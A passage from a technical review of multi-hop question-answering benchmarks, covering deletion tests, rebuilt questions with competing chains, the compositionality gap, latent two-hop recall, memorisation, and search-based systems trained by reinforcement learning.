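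BNR scores all of these routes the same. A model that remembers who succeeded Sam Nujoma and a model that picks the only successor mentioned in the passages both still answer correctly when the Nujoma passage is deleted. BNR also measures only answers, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether a model used a given hop internally. They also acknowledge that most of their figures rest on a single run per condition.

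### Rebuilding the questions

The same paper tries to turn existing questions into ones that need every hop. One example asks where a manuscript by a certain man's son is on display. The program makes three changes:

1. **It renames the entities.** Alan Reed, his son's manuscript *River Notes* and the North Museum become Evan Hale, *Winter Letters* and the Harbor Museum, both in the question and in the evidence. The answer is now a fictional fact that no model can remember.
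2. **It splits some of the relations.** The text no longer says outright that the Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters*. One sentence lists the manuscript under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue, and another names the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.
3. **It adds complete competing chains.** Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. The passages now mention two museums with manuscripts, and a reader has to check who is Evan's son to choose between them.

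The program inserts the new sentences into the original passages and changes nothing else in them. For every hop, it builds at least one competing chain that is wrong only at that hop. In a chain for the authorship hop, for example, the son might have *translated* another manuscript, which hangs in another museum.

Tao and colleagues finalized the set of 790 rebuilt questions, REALHOP-MuSiQue, before they ran any deletion tests, so they did not select questions for a high BNR. Two annotators checked 100 of the questions, and a third settled disagreements. Two questions were faulty, both because a pronoun referred to the wrong person.

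On these questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy fell to between 68.5% and 83.5%, depending on the model. BNR rose by about the same amount, 67 to 70 points, on the questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. Little of the rise therefore seems to come from the loss of questions that the models now got wrong, which BNR doesn't count. About two thirds of the wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing chain. The same repairs raised BNR from about 7% to 89% on 81 questions from FRAMES, another dataset whose questions combine several Wikipedia articles.

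To find out which change mattered, the team tested 73 MuSiQue questions in five versions. The team measured BNR only for the three current models, because six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, got too few of the rebuilt questions right. "Strict" competing chains go wrong only at the hop they target, while "flexible" ones may instead go wrong at a later hop.

| Version | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
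|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Renamed and split evidence only | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With flexible competing chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| With strict competing chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| With both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

In the second version, the models can't recall the answers, yet the current ones lost only about two points of accuracy. So they had not depended on memory to answer the original questions, even if memory often let them answer after a deletion. BNR more than doubled, but only to 57.9%, probably because the context contained only one fictional chain, so a model could still find the only museum that fitted. The competing chains removed that shortcut and raised BNR by another 33 points. The comparison therefore roughly separates memory from shortcuts in the text, which a single BNR can't do. The separation is not exact because the second version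 splits relations as well as renaming entities.

The table also shows how much models have improved. Current models were 29 points ahead of earlier ones on the original questions and 63 points ahead with all the competing chains added. GPT-4o fell from 71.2% to 16.4%, whereas Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 93.2% to 89.0%. The current models' average of 82.8% with all the competing chains, along with a BNR of 91.3%, is good evidence that they can connect two to four hops when they can't reach the answer any other way. It is much better evidence than their higher score on the original questions.

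### Other datasets with false chains

Several earlier datasets also add false chains, and their builders mostly judged them by how far models' scores fell. For Plausible Distractors, Bhuiya and colleagues added false chains generated by GPT-4 to HotpotQA questions. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter* and the answer is Adam Dawes. The false passages describe a 1983 combat game by Atari and name Jonathan Fields as the creator of its 2003 remake, and GPT-4 gave his name as the answer.

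Experiments on now-outdated models suggest that it matters whether the false passages form a complete chain. GPT-3.5 lost 24 points of F1 overall, but only 16 when all the false passages imitated the second hop. A Longformer trained on HotpotQA instead lost more when the false passages imitated only the second hop, probably because it was matching words, and those passages share the most words with the question and the answer sentence. GPT-3.5 also lost more when there were more false chains, about 21 points with two false passages and 35 with four.

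FalseCoTQA (Serbanescu, Alavi and colleagues, 2025) adds what it calls "knowledge-grounded" false chains. Tao and colleagues audited 300 questions from FalseCoTQA's MuSiQue part and 300 from Plausible Distractors with the same three models. The false chains stayed in the context throughout.

| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, drop-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |
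| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |

FalseCoTQA was far harder for the models, but its BNR was slightly lower. A question can be hard without needing every hop, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that every hop is needed. The control is also less clean on FalseCoTQA, where deleting an ordinary distractor lowered scores by four points, so some of its BNR may be noise.

Both sets have much higher BNRs than the standard datasets but much lower ones than REALHOP-MuSiQue. One reason Plausible Distractors scores lower is that it keeps the real names, so a model that remembers who made the *Spy Hunter* remake can ignore the false chain. Renaming without competing chains gave 57.9%, and competing chains without renaming gave 48.9%, although those two figures come from different questions. Getting above 90% seems to require both changes.

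CRiT-QA, by Yun and colleagues, has both features but handles names differently. A language model turns each MuSiQue decomposition into a chain of facts, replaces every answer in the chain with an invented one, and rewrites the gold passages to match. It then writes one false chain for each hop, using entities of the same type as the true ones. The two models tested scored 0 on exact match without the passages, so they can't answer from memory.

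Names that appear in the question itself stay real, however. One MuSiQue question asks who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. In a version built this way, the film would keep its name while the distributor and its founder became fictional, so the passages would contradict what a model had learned. Yun and colleagues measured the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. With only the true gold passages, it scored 59.1 on exact match. The rewritten passages lowered this to 50.9, and the false chains lowered it further to 47.7. (The paper's main results give 44.3 for the same final set-up.)

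Invented facts therefore lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than the false chains did, the opposite of the result for current models in the REALHOP test. The models and scoring differ, but a likely cause is that CRiT-QA's invented facts contradict what the model has memorized. REALHOP's do not, because it also renames the entities in the question. A model that gives the real founder on CRiT-QA has relied on its memory instead of the text, which may have little to do with its ability to connect hops.

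Scores on CRiT-QA also fall as the number of hops grows. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model, dropped from 43.5 exact match on two-hop questions to 31.1 on four-hop ones. But four-hop questions also come with four false chains, compared with two for two-hop questions, so the extra distractors may have caused the drop. Yun and colleagues did not run a deletion test, so CRiT-QA's BNR is unknown.

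*CofCA*, a benchmark by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), goes further, with new questions about passages that contain invented facts. GPT-4, now long outdated, had an exact-match score of 69.9 on the Wikipedia-based datasets and 53.1 on CofCA. The models sometimes got the final answer right after getting intermediate steps wrong, much as Tang and colleagues had found with the systems of 2020.

### How much of the remaining error is in the answer keys?

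Current models score about 87% on MuSiQue, missing about one question in eight, and faulty questions account for a large part of those errors. The comparison above uses the 73 questions left after Tao and colleagues discarded the seven defective ones from a set of 80. Current models averaged 94.9% on those 73. If they had missed all seven discarded questions, they would have averaged 86.6% on the full 80, close to the 87.4% they scored on the 790. By that estimate, defective questions account for about two thirds of the errors. The estimate may be too high, because the models may have got one or two of the seven right, or too low, because the auditors looked for faults only among questions that models tended to miss. The sample is also small, and two wrong answers change a model's score on the 73 questions by almost three points.

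In 2021, the best model scored 25 points higher on HotpotQA than on MuSiQue. The 2026 panel scored six points lower on HotpotQA than on MuSiQue, even though HotpotQA has shorter chains and a lower BNR. If the models had trouble with the reasoning, they should have scored lower on MuSiQue. Vendrow and colleagues had found many open-ended questions with incomplete answer keys in HotpotQA, and these are a more plausible explanation.

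Some flaws in questions don't lower a model's score. The automated check by Zhang and colleagues found valid alternative answers for 19.7% of MuSiQue questions, more than for HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 2026 panel got only 12.6% of MuSiQue questions wrong, so it must often have given the reference answer when another answer was also valid. Zhang and colleagues' models could also search for evidence, whereas the 20 supplied passages may support only one of the answers.

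Other faults affect BNR more than accuracy. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on finding multi-hop relations in text, checked whether the documents support each link in the gold chains. At least one link lacked support in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) and in 95 of 6,785 two-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA (1.4%). Ho and colleagues found a much higher rate in 2WikiMultiHopQA by hand, with 8 mismatches in 100 questions, so *ConRAG*'s check may wrongly accept sentences that mention the right names without stating the relation.

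If a gold passage lacks the fact it should supply (a broken link), deleting it changes nothing, and the question's BNR score falls. If 15% of MuSiQue questions had one broken link, the highest possible BNR would be about six points below 100%. The models scored 27.4%, so broken links can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

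## Can models answer from memory, and can they combine remembered facts?

All three datasets take their facts from Wikipedia, which language models are trained on, so models can answer many of the questions without the passages. GPT-5, for example, has a closed-book F1 of 37.6 on MuSiQue. Current models probably score higher on the other two datasets than on MuSiQue, because both were easier to answer without passages in 2021 and half of 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions offer a choice of two answers.

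Combining remembered facts is harder for models than recalling them. They usually succeed if they can write out the steps, but often fail if they have to answer immediately, even when they know every fact. The newest models do much better at answering immediately than those of 2024.

### Knowing the facts and having seen the question

A model that answers "Pohamba" to the Namibia question without any passages may have learned from Wikipedia that Nujoma was the first president and that Pohamba succeeded him, and combined the two facts. Or it may have seen the question and its answer in a copy of MuSiQue, which has been public since 2021. Closed-book scoring gives the same credit in both cases, although only the first involves the two hops.

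Models appear to know more and more of the facts. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, list HotpotQA among the datasets whose sources are common in training data. They measured how much models could answer from memory on CRAG, a set of questions about films and sports from March 2024. Qwen2-72B, with training data up to June 2023, answered 24% of the film questions from memory. Qwen2.5-72B, with data up to October 2023, answered 34%, and Qwen3-32B, with data up to mid-2024, answered 44%.

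The training data for the first two models was collected before the questions were written, so the 10-point gain between them must come from knowing more facts or from being a better model, not from exposure to the questions. Qwen3's training data could include both the facts and the questions. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are older than all of these models, so the same comparison can't show whether a gain on those datasets comes from exposure to the questions.

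When GPT-5 broke MuSiQue questions into searches, it often supplied bridge entities that the searches had not returned, which suggests that it remembered the underlying facts and not just the final answers. It may also have seen some of the questions. A model that had memorised only the questions should answer whole questions correctly but get their single-hop parts wrong. A model that knows the facts but can't combine them shows the opposite pattern, which researchers have studied much more.

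### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions and, separately, the two parts of each question. Compositional Celebrities, the larger of their two datasets, has about 8,600 questions that combine facts in unlikely ways, such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" Few web pages state the answer outright, but many give her birthplace or Mexico's calling code. The other dataset, Bamboogle, has 125 handwritten questions that Google's search engine got wrong at the time.

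The compositionality gap counts only questions for which the model knows both parts:

gap = (both parts right, whole question wrong) / (both parts right)

If a model gets both parts right for 60 questions but answers the whole question correctly for only 36 of them, the gap is 24/60 = 40%. Press and colleagues found a gap of roughly this size for GPT-3 models of every size. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining them.

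The gap has since narrowed, but increasing model size alone has not closed it. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks with 100 examples each. Two use facts, such as the birth year of a book's author. The other two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym and for a small calculation.

| Models | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
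| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, then o4-mini, which reasons in writing | 49% | 18% |

Llama 3 did not improve when it went from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, so the table is more useful for the pattern than for the absolute numbers. Among models released around the same time, the largest drop came with o4-mini, which could write before answering, although it differs from GPT-4o in other ways too.

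Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, object that the gap mixes failures to recall facts with failures to combine them. A model may answer a single-hop question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. If each attempt to recall a fact succeeds independently with probability *p*, a model that combines facts perfectly will still fail 1 − *p*² of the two-hop questions whose parts it has just answered correctly. At *p* = 0.8 that is 36%, nearly the whole gap that Press and colleagues reported.

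To remove this effect, Yu and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model answered several rewordings of the question correctly. Their 390 test questions are about dates and the order of events. The stricter rule lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model, so unreliable recall explains a fairly small part of the gap. The remaining gap varied widely among three small models that knew the facts about equally well. On the simplest questions, which ask which of two events came first, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. DeepHermes-3 did no better than guessing, which is right half the time, though these samples are tiny.

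Letting the models reason in writing fixed 70% to 75% of the failures on questions whose parts they reliably knew. Press and colleagues had found a similar benefit from prompting the model to ask itself follow-up questions and answer them before giving the final answer. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes a stricter version with three prompts. The model is first asked for the bridge entity, then asked the second-hop question with its own answer filled in, and finally shown both parts with its answers and asked the original question. Without such help, models in that study failed up to 18% of the two-hop questions whose parts they had answered correctly.

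Once a model writes down an intermediate answer such as "Sam Nujoma", the second hop becomes an ordinary single-hop question. A closed-book score on MuSiQue therefore depends on both what the model knows and whether it could write out intermediate answers before giving the final one.

### How to find a bridge entity that the model never writes

In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues tested whether models can take both hops internally and write only the answer, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether the prompt made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally. They then checked whether stronger recall made the answer more consistent with what the model said about his mother when asked directly. For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed both effects, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first hop. Larger models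 did better on the first hop but not on the second.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity with the "logit lens". A language model processes text in a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a word. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers to show which words the model is closest to at that point. When Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym showed up in the middle layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not show up at all.

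The model may therefore link some films directly to a year without using the director, although the method can also miss information that the model stores in another form. Examples tended to show either a clear trace of the middle step or almost none. The trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so a right answer is poor evidence that a model used the middle step. Success also depended strongly on the relation, and the gap for this model ranged from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks.

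Where the trace does exist, researchers disagree about how to interpret it. In a model examined in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity became clear by the fifth layer, at the words for the first relation, and the second hop followed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes that models resolve the hops one after another in layer order. It argues that facts also become easier to recall from one word of the prompt to the next, so information about a later hop need not come after information about the earlier one.

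### Testing two-hop recall by its answers

A simpler approach is to make the model answer immediately and rule out other explanations for a right answer. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They dropped chains in which two non-adjacent entities were directly linked, since a model could then skip a step, and chains in which an earlier entity's name contained a later one's. They also dropped chains that included a fact the model didn't know. In a second version, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, alongside 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

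With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered every two-hop question when the facts were in the prompt. From memory, they answered 37% to 64%, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. On questions with four or more hops, they answered at most 12% from memory. Four years after the GPT-3 study, the gap had not closed in these open models when they answered immediately.

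A small model can fail to combine facts even when it is given them. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about invented people and places, with the facts in the prompt, and report that it failed 88.9% of the questions whose parts it could answer. The rows of their table add up to 28 failures in 36 questions, or 78%, but this is still far worse than the much larger models, which had perfect two-hop scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also links this ability to size. On a very simple two-hop test about birth years, only models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

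Closed models have improved faster. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A model is unlikely to have memorised that connection, since nobody has a reason to write about it. Greenblatt also made sure that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and left out phrases like "the 17th US president", which are so closely tied to a name that they hardly count as a hop. An answer was marked wrong if the model wrote anything before it.

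| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the last two rows, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers carry no information but give the model more processing before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt forced it to start answering and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated its scores.

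GPT-6 Astra, a later model, goes further. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 new questions and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In one series, the model has to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each row below describes the city less directly than the row above.

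| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Twenty-four questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and the published examples are ones that Sol did badly on. But nobody could have seen the questions before, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens, so Astra's lead over Sol is hard to dismiss. Subramani suspects that Astra's design helps. Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers more than once, and this may give it a second chance to look up a fact.

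### Which facts can a model combine?

Small controlled experiments suggest that looping alone does not enable models to combine remembered facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on an artificial set of facts and tested them on two-hop questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. An ordinary transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of these questions. Another looped design, which passes the bridge entity on as if it were a word, succeeded when trained only on answers. When it was trained on every word, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it still recalled both facts.

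In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled single facts about a held-out group of people with up to 97% accuracy, but almost always failed questions that combined two facts, such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts couldn't combine two of them without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data models need to answer without writing out their reasoning grows exponentially with the number of hops.

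Models therefore seem to combine a fact more easily if it appeared in a longer chain during training. Facts about well-known people and places often appear this way in Wikipedia, which probably helps models on HotpotQA. It also means that a test built from invented facts underestimates how well models combine famous ones.

### Scoring each step: Omanic and AgenticRAGTracer

Two datasets from 2026 address these problems by including the steps as well as the final answer. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built *Omanic* by having a language model extend two-hop MuSiQue questions to four hops, starting from their answers and adding facts from Wikidata. Each question includes at least one calculation. One asks which political party was founded in the country of *Candida*'s author N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose 3 people from 7. The answers to the four steps are Bernard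 Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

Omanic's test set has 967 human-checked questions, out of 1,172 candidates, and its training set has 10,296 program-generated ones. To keep the training questions hard, Gu and colleagues deleted 3,415 that at least two of four small models answered correctly. They wrongly say that MuSiQue lacks annotations for each step, but its decompositions include every intermediate answer. Omanic's advantage is that all its questions have four hops and that it comes with scores for each hop.

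Omanic supplies four possible answers but no passages, so it tests memory and reasoning together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 55% correct when told to answer directly and 73% when told to reason first. When the models knew all four parts of a question, they averaged about 60% when answering directly, and reasoning in writing added 22 points. The compositionality gap, the share of these questions they still got wrong, was therefore about 40% without written steps and 18% with them. When the models got three of the four parts wrong, reasoning didn't help.

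These gaps call for some caution. Answer options help a model whose reasoning has gone wrong. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 71% when it had options, but only 27% exact match when it had to produce the answer itself. The "direct" answers were also not always direct, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 611 tokens.

*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,305 questions for systems that search Wikipedia, screened to remove those that a model could answer from memory.

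| Type | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hop needs the one before ("inference") | 393 | 111 | 84 | 588 |
| Starts by comparing two things | 471 | 182 | 64 | 717 |

A language model wrote single-hop questions from Wikipedia pages that the older datasets don't use, and then joined them. At each stage the program discarded questions that a model could answer with no documents or with one document missing, and questions it couldn't answer with all of them. People then checked every remaining question. Removing questions that can be answered with one document missing is the same idea as a BNR test, but You and colleagues applied it while building the dataset. They name GPT-4o-mini as their default model for such steps. Like MuSiQue's filter for questions answerable without context, the screen is limited by the strength of the model used, and a stronger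 model will remember more.

The longer questions are built from shorter ones, so an evaluator can see how far along a chain a system gets. GPT-5 answered 22.6% of the four-hop inference questions correctly by exact match, or 39.3% according to a judge model. Among the shorter versions of those questions, the longest it could answer had 2.4 hops on average.

You et al. also claim that models can often answer the older datasets' questions from memory, but they don't report how often. Their example is a HotpotQA question about which White House chief of staff, born in 1950, took office when Elaine Duke became Secretary of Homeland Security. The passage on Duke names John F. Kelly, so the example shows a shortcut in the text rather than an answer from memory.

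### Is answering from memory cheating?

Trivedi and colleagues treated answering from memory as a flaw when they built MuSiQue, so they required that a model fail each hop without the passages. Lin and colleagues argue that remembered answers make it impossible to tell how much searching helps a model. For example, searching accounted for only part of the MuSiQue score of a search system built on GPT-5.

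However, a reader who already knows that Belfast is in Northern Ireland does nothing wrong by skipping the passage that says so. HotpotQA was designed to test whether systems could combine facts from different documents. Models remembered few facts at the time, so there was little reason to stop them from using memory in a reading test.

Both sides can be right, because they want to measure different things. In a test of whether a model can combine facts, it matters little where the facts came from, as long as the model combined them. A test of whether it reads its documents has to keep memory out, since memory can also be out of date or conflict with the passages. For example, a model that knows Buddy Hield's current team may get the HotpotQA question about him wrong because its knowledge is newer than the passages. Both tests have a problem if the model has already seen the question itself,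 because it can then answer without the documents or the intermediate facts.

### New names and new documents

Renaming the entities in a question removes most of what a model can recall about them but keeps the question's structure. Researchers can then compare a model's answers to the same question before and after renaming, as Tao and colleagues did for REALHOP.

Renaming has drawbacks, however. Detkov and colleagues found that accuracy on six-hop chains was 4% to 29% when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, and 36% to 71% when it used the real ones. A test with invented names can therefore understate how well a model will do on real documents. Invented names also make closed-book testing impossible. Yu and colleagues had to leave their invented people and places out of their main results, because no model has learned anything about them. A renamed dataset also stops being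 new to a model once the model has been trained on it.

Lin and colleagues instead write questions about documents published after a model's training. Their program, HybridRAG-Bench, collects scientific papers from a chosen period, extracts a network of facts and has a language model write questions that follow paths through the network. They made 2,869 questions in three fields and class about a third of them as ordinary or difficult multi-hop. The rest include single-hop, counterfactual and open-ended questions.

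Question sets generated from new papers rely on the assumption that a model can't remember the answers because the papers are newer than its training data. But new papers repeat many old facts, so the answer to a question about a well-known method may already be in an older paper. A closed-book run on each new set would show how often this happens. Each set also goes out of date with the next generation of models. The program can easily make a new one, but scores on questions about different papers are hard to compare from one year to the next, whereas a renamed MuSiQue question can be compared with the original.

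## What changes when the passages must first be found?

When a system has to find its own passages, comparison questions stay about as hard as before, but questions with a bridge entity become much harder because the system can't search for that entity until it has solved the first hop. Systems usually handle this by alternating between reasoning and searching, and since 2025 several groups have trained models to do so by reinforcement learning. Scores also depend on which collection of text the system searches, and papers do not always make clear which one they used.

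### The second passage shares few words with the question

One HotpotQA question is "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia passage names the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but not the country. The passage on Mack Rides identifies the company as German, but a search using the question is unlikely to return that passage, whether the search engine compares words or meanings, because nothing in the question points to Mack Rides rather than any other manufacturer.

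HotpotQA's 2018 baseline shows how much having to find the passages affects performance. For the full-wiki setting, Yang and colleagues shortlisted up to 5,000 passages that shared words or word pairs with the question and ranked them by tf-idf. They then gave the top ten to the same model they had trained on supplied passages. The table gives answer F1 on the development set.

| Question type | Supplied passages | Full-wiki search |
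|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 59.09 | 30.42 |
| Comparison | 55.05 | 50.70 |

Comparison questions usually name both entities, so a search on their wording can find both passages. Their scores also had less room to fall, since a guess between two named options is right about half the time. Scores on bridge questions fell by almost half. The top ten retrieved passages contained about 56% of the gold passages, or on average little more than one of the two that each question needs.

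Finding evidence and reading it were separate difficulties. The baseline had answered the "train-medium" questions correctly when given the passages, but the gold passages for these questions were about as hard to find as those for the hard questions (average rank 288, against 304 in the development set).

However, the passage with the answer is not always the harder one to find. In a sample of 1,000 development questions, the answer passage ranked 98th on average, compared with 304th for gold passages in general. A few very low ranks can distort such averages, but the result fits Jiang and Bansal's complaint that many final hops, like the one about Kasper Schmeichel's father, are too specific.

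### Alternating between reasoning and search

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, proposed using each sentence of a model's written reasoning as the next search query. Their method, IRCoT, requires no training, only some worked examples in the prompt. On the Lost Gravity question it works like this:

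1. The program searches with the question and retrieves the passage on the roller coaster.
2. The model reads the passage and writes that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity. If it writes more than one sentence, the program discards the rest.
3. The program searches with that sentence, which contains the name "Mack Rides", and retrieves the passage on the company.
4. The model writes that Mack Rides is a German company, and then that the answer is Germany.
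5. The words "answer is" end the loop. The model reads all the collected passages, at most 15, and answers the question afresh.

The search engine was BM25, a refinement of tf-idf that also matches words. On 500 questions from each dataset, GPT-3 had these F1 scores:

| Dataset | No search | One search | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
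| MuSiQue | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 |

GPT-3 is long outdated, but the comparison between the columns is still useful. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, searching repeatedly helped more than the first search did. It also found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the gold passages, depending on the dataset.

To answer one MuSiQue question, a model must find when the governorship ended in the city where the author of *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. After one search, GPT-3 correctly named the author, Pope John XXIII, but wrote that he died in Rome and answered 1870. With a search after every sentence, it wrote that he died in Vatican City and correctly answered 1952. But searching after every sentence requires a separate call to the model for each one, and a wrong sentence becomes a misleading query.

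Models that have memorized more facts can instead search for a bridge entity that no passage has given them, as GPT-5 often did on MuSiQue. Some systems encourage this. The system in *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) checks the finding for each hop against a passage before moving on. On MuSiQue, if six queries for a hop have failed, it prompts the model to guess the answer and searches for the guess.

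### Which text does the system search?

HotpotQA comes with its own corpus, the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue instead supply passages with each question, so researchers testing search on them must choose a corpus. To test IRCoT, Trivedi and colleagues built a corpus for each of these two datasets by pooling the gold and distractor passages from all its questions.

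| Corpus | Passages |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA's Wikipedia openings | 5,233,329 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA's pooled passages | 430,225 |
| MuSiQue's pooled passages, as Trivedi and colleagues count them | 139,416 |
| MuSiQue's pooled passages, as Jeong and colleagues count them | about 84,000 |

Jeong and colleagues followed the same procedure for MuSiQue but got a smaller pool, perhaps because they left out the test questions. Their HotpotQA corpus is about 62 times as large as their MuSiQue one. Searching the MuSiQue pool is probably much easier than searching all of Wikipedia, because far fewer passages compete with the gold ones for any query and the pool is certain to contain the gold passages. However, an unusually high share of its passages are plausible distractors, since somebody wrote a question about each one.

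Scores on the two datasets therefore aren't comparable. With the 2024 model GPT-4o, Jeong and colleagues' system had an F1 of 67.2 on HotpotQA and 51.9 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's questions are harder, with longer chains, but the search behind them is easier, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of either difference. Even in the small pool, search was the main obstacle. Jeong and colleagues attribute about 76% of the failures on MuSiQue to evidence that the search engine did not find.

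Scores on the same dataset can also be hard to compare. The caption of Jeong and colleagues' results table gives a corpus of five million passages for both datasets, but their appendix gives 84,000 for MuSiQue. The table also lists an F1 of 43.8 for IRCoT on MuSiQue, which is its score on two-hop questions. It scored 36.5 on questions of all lengths.

Searching one full copy of Wikipedia for every dataset would make the search task more uniform, but it could make some questions harder to interpret. Most HotpotQA questions stay clear in this setting because Yang and colleagues told the dataset's workers to use complete names. MuSiQue's questions came with 20 passages, which can settle what an ambiguous name refers to. The 9% of MuSiQue questions that Park and colleagues found to be ambiguous are therefore likely to cause more trouble when a system can search all of Wikipedia.

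### Training models to search

IRCoT searches after every sentence, whether or not the model needs more information. In 2025, several groups used reinforcement learning to teach models when to search and what to search for. The model reasons in writing and can insert a search query between special markers. The program runs the query, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue until it gives an answer. Training uses an outcome reward, so no one has to write example searches or mark the useful ones. (Other researchers use similar rewards to train models on long supplied contexts.)

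*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a dataset of real queries to Google. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained only on MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions and used the answer's F1 as the reward. An answer with no correct words still received 0.1 if the model had followed the required format. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also used outcome rewards, but trained in two stages, and its model can switch to searching the live web.

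On the Earl of Exeter question, an F1 reward would give a model 0.83 for stopping at the father. An exact-match reward would give it zero, but would also give zero for a correct answer in different words.

Jin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues exclude the retrieved text from the training signal, so the model learns only from what it wrote itself. When Jin and colleagues included the retrieved text, exact match on MuSiQue fell from 19.6 to 10.8.

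The table shows exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter models, using the version of each system with the higher average. The comparison rows show the best competing method from the same paper, chosen separately for each dataset. Bamboogle is the set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions from Press and colleagues.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
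| Search-R1 | 43.3 (in training) | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| Best competing method | 29.9 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| ReSearch | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 (in training) | 42.4 |
| Best competing method | 34.4 | 27.9 | 8.7 | 24.8 |

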